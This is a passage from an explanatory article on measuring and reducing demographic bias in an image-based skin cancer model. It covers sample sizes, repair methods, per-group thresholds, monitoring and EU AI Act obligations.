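If the error of interest is a missed cancer, only patients who have cancer count toward the sample size. At a clinic where one patient in 20 has it, finding 1,090 cases per group takes about 21,800 patients per group. Comparing many groups raises the number of cases needed, because each extra comparison is another chance of a false finding. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and the simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by 45. The clinic would then need about 2,300 cases per group.

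The formula also assumes that the pictures are independent, and pictures of one person usually aren't. If a model fails on one photograph of a patient's arm, it will probably fail on the next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of pictures per person and ρ measures how alike the results are for one person, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five pictures per person, as in Casual Conversations v2, and an invented ρ of 0.5, the factor is 3. The clinic would then need about 3,270 pictures from 654 people in each group.

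Dollar Street has the same problem because it includes about 53 pictures per home. Even with a ρ of 0.1, the roughly 2,650 pictures from its 50 high-income homes would give about as much information as 430 independent ones. At accuracies near 80%, that is enough to detect a gap of about eight points. The gaps of more than 20 points in Meta's results are therefore large enough to detect, but Dollar Street would be a poor way to show that a gap had closed.

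Groups defined by several traits at once can be too small to compare reliably. FHIBE's labels define 1,234 combinations of age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine pictures each. When comparing the best-served and worst-served groups, Xiang and colleagues used only groups with at least ten people and set a stricter significance level to account for the number of pairs. Even so, a test on a group of ten can detect only very large gaps. For groups this small, the clinic should report the uncertainty and not treat "no significant difference" as evidence of equal treatment.

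Collecting more pictures with proper consent is expensive. Sony's team paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, plus about $450,000 in fixed costs such as quality checks and legal services. It kept 10,318 pictures, so each one cost about $74 before staff time. Thousands of the rejected pictures had faulty consent or copyright forms, and the team suspected that thousands more showed someone other than the sender. A clinic can avoid some of these costs because it already knows its patients, though it still needs their permission or another legal basis.

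### Fine-tuning and repairs

The next step is to fine-tune the backbone on pictures that represent the clinic's patients, including pictures that contradict any link the backbone may have learned. For example, if most photographs of cancers in the training set show older people, the clinic should add cancers in younger people and harmless moles in older ones. The evidence for this step is fairly good, because changing the fine-tuning pictures has removed much of the bias in controlled tests. Fine-tuning this way doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, since some groups may be harder to diagnose even with equal numbers of pictures.

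If a gap remains, the team can try several repairs without pretraining the backbone again. When Wang and Russakovsky balanced their fine-tuning images further, their model's AUC fell only slightly. Askari and Golnari saw a similarly small loss in performance when they removed demographic information from the embeddings, but in one model this reversed the gap for the oldest patients.

Training only the last layer takes the least computation, because the team computes each picture's embedding once and can then train a new classifier on an ordinary computer. When Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained the last layer on more varied pictures, average accuracy on Dollar Street rose but accuracy on stoves fell. Salman and colleagues found that this method can't always undo a link that a frozen backbone has learned. If last-layer training fails on balanced data, the team should fine-tune more of the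 network.

Separate thresholds for each group leave the model unchanged. Suppose, with invented figures, that the clinic tests 1,000 older and 1,000 younger patients, and that 100 in each group have cancer:

| Patients and threshold | Cancers found, of 100 | False alarms, of 900 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| Older, shared threshold | 80 | 90 |
| Younger, shared threshold | 65 | 36 |
| Younger, lower threshold | 80 | 99 |

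Lowering the threshold for younger patients finds 15 more cancers and causes 63 more false alarms, or about four for each extra cancer. Many doctors would accept that ratio. It could be much worse in other uses, and the team can learn it only from its own test data. The system also has to know each person's group when it makes the decision.

Separate thresholds may be illegal in hiring. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores by race, color, religion, sex or national origin in employment tests. A US employer would have to reduce the gap in the model itself or stop using the model.

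### Testing the finished system and watching it in use

After any repair, the clinic has to test the whole system again on patients whose data were not used for training, fine-tuning or choosing the threshold. The earlier test of the backbone isn't enough, because fine-tuning can add bias as well as remove it, and a threshold can create a gap in missed cancers between groups with the same AUC. The clinic should test with its own cameras and mix of patients, because results from one hospital may not hold at another. For example, a frozen DINOv3 was much less accurate on skin images collected differently.

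A paired test can help when a group is small. *AI alignment in medical imaging* studies bias using generated counterfactual images with altered racial attributes. If a system's diagnosis changes along with the attribute, the system may be relying on race or something closely tied to it. Each image serves as its own comparison, so the test can need fewer patients. But the image generator may also change signs of disease, in which case a changed diagnosis is weak evidence that the system relies on race. The method is useful alongside a test on real patients but doesn't replace one.

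Monitoring has the least direct evidence. The main argument for it is that accuracy and gaps between groups differ from one collection to another, and a clinic's patients, cameras and software change over time. The team can track the mix of incoming pictures, the share of each group that the system flags, and confirmed errors by group. It should also rerun a fixed test whenever it updates the backbone, the classifier or the threshold.

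Confirmed errors accumulate slowly. Suppose the clinic sees 40 patients a week from its smaller group, and two of them have cancer. Detecting a drop from 80% to 75% in the share of cancers found would require 1,090 cancer cases, which would take more than ten years to collect. Detecting a drop to 60% would require only about 80 cases, or 40 weeks. Clinics that use the same system can pool their results to find smaller gaps sooner.

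Missed cancers are also hard to count, because a patient the system clears may never come back. The clinic can ask a dermatologist to check a random sample of cleared pictures from each group. Otherwise, its records will mostly contain errors that someone happened to notice.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's most relevant rules on training data and bias cover systems it classes as high-risk, and they don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment and AI in products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed the start of the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market before the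 rules start to apply to it must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

The Act counts software that identifies people at a distance as high-risk, but not software whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. Bank software that compares a selfie with a passport photo would probably not count as high-risk, even though its errors can lock customers out.

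Article 10, on data governance, will require developers of high-risk systems to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and to look for harmful biases in the data and take steps to correct them. The clinic could show that its own photographs meet these requirements, but it is much harder to see how it could do so for more than a billion Instagram pictures it has never seen.

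Under the amended Article 25, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. This might help the clinic get information about the backbone, but the duty doesn't apply to suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source license, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A clinic that downloads an open backbone may therefore have no right to information from its developer.

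Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Authorities have been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*. It is doubtful that the duty covers image-only backbones. The Act's definition mentions self-supervision at scale, but the Commission's guidance focuses on models that generate language, images or video.

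Testing by group also requires sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The July 2026 amendment added Article 4a, which lets developers and users of any AI system process such information to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, is not enough. They must restrict access to the information, must not share it, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. The European Union states that this permission creates no duty to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk class.

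Datasheets and model cards are mostly voluntary, although the AI Act's list of technical documents for high-risk systems includes datasheets on the training data and its origin. For medical software, regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom jointly published ten guiding principles in 2021, which include using data that represent the intended patients, testing on data independent of the training data, and monitoring after release. The principles are not binding and set no limit on the gap between groups, so the clinic still has to choose and justify one.
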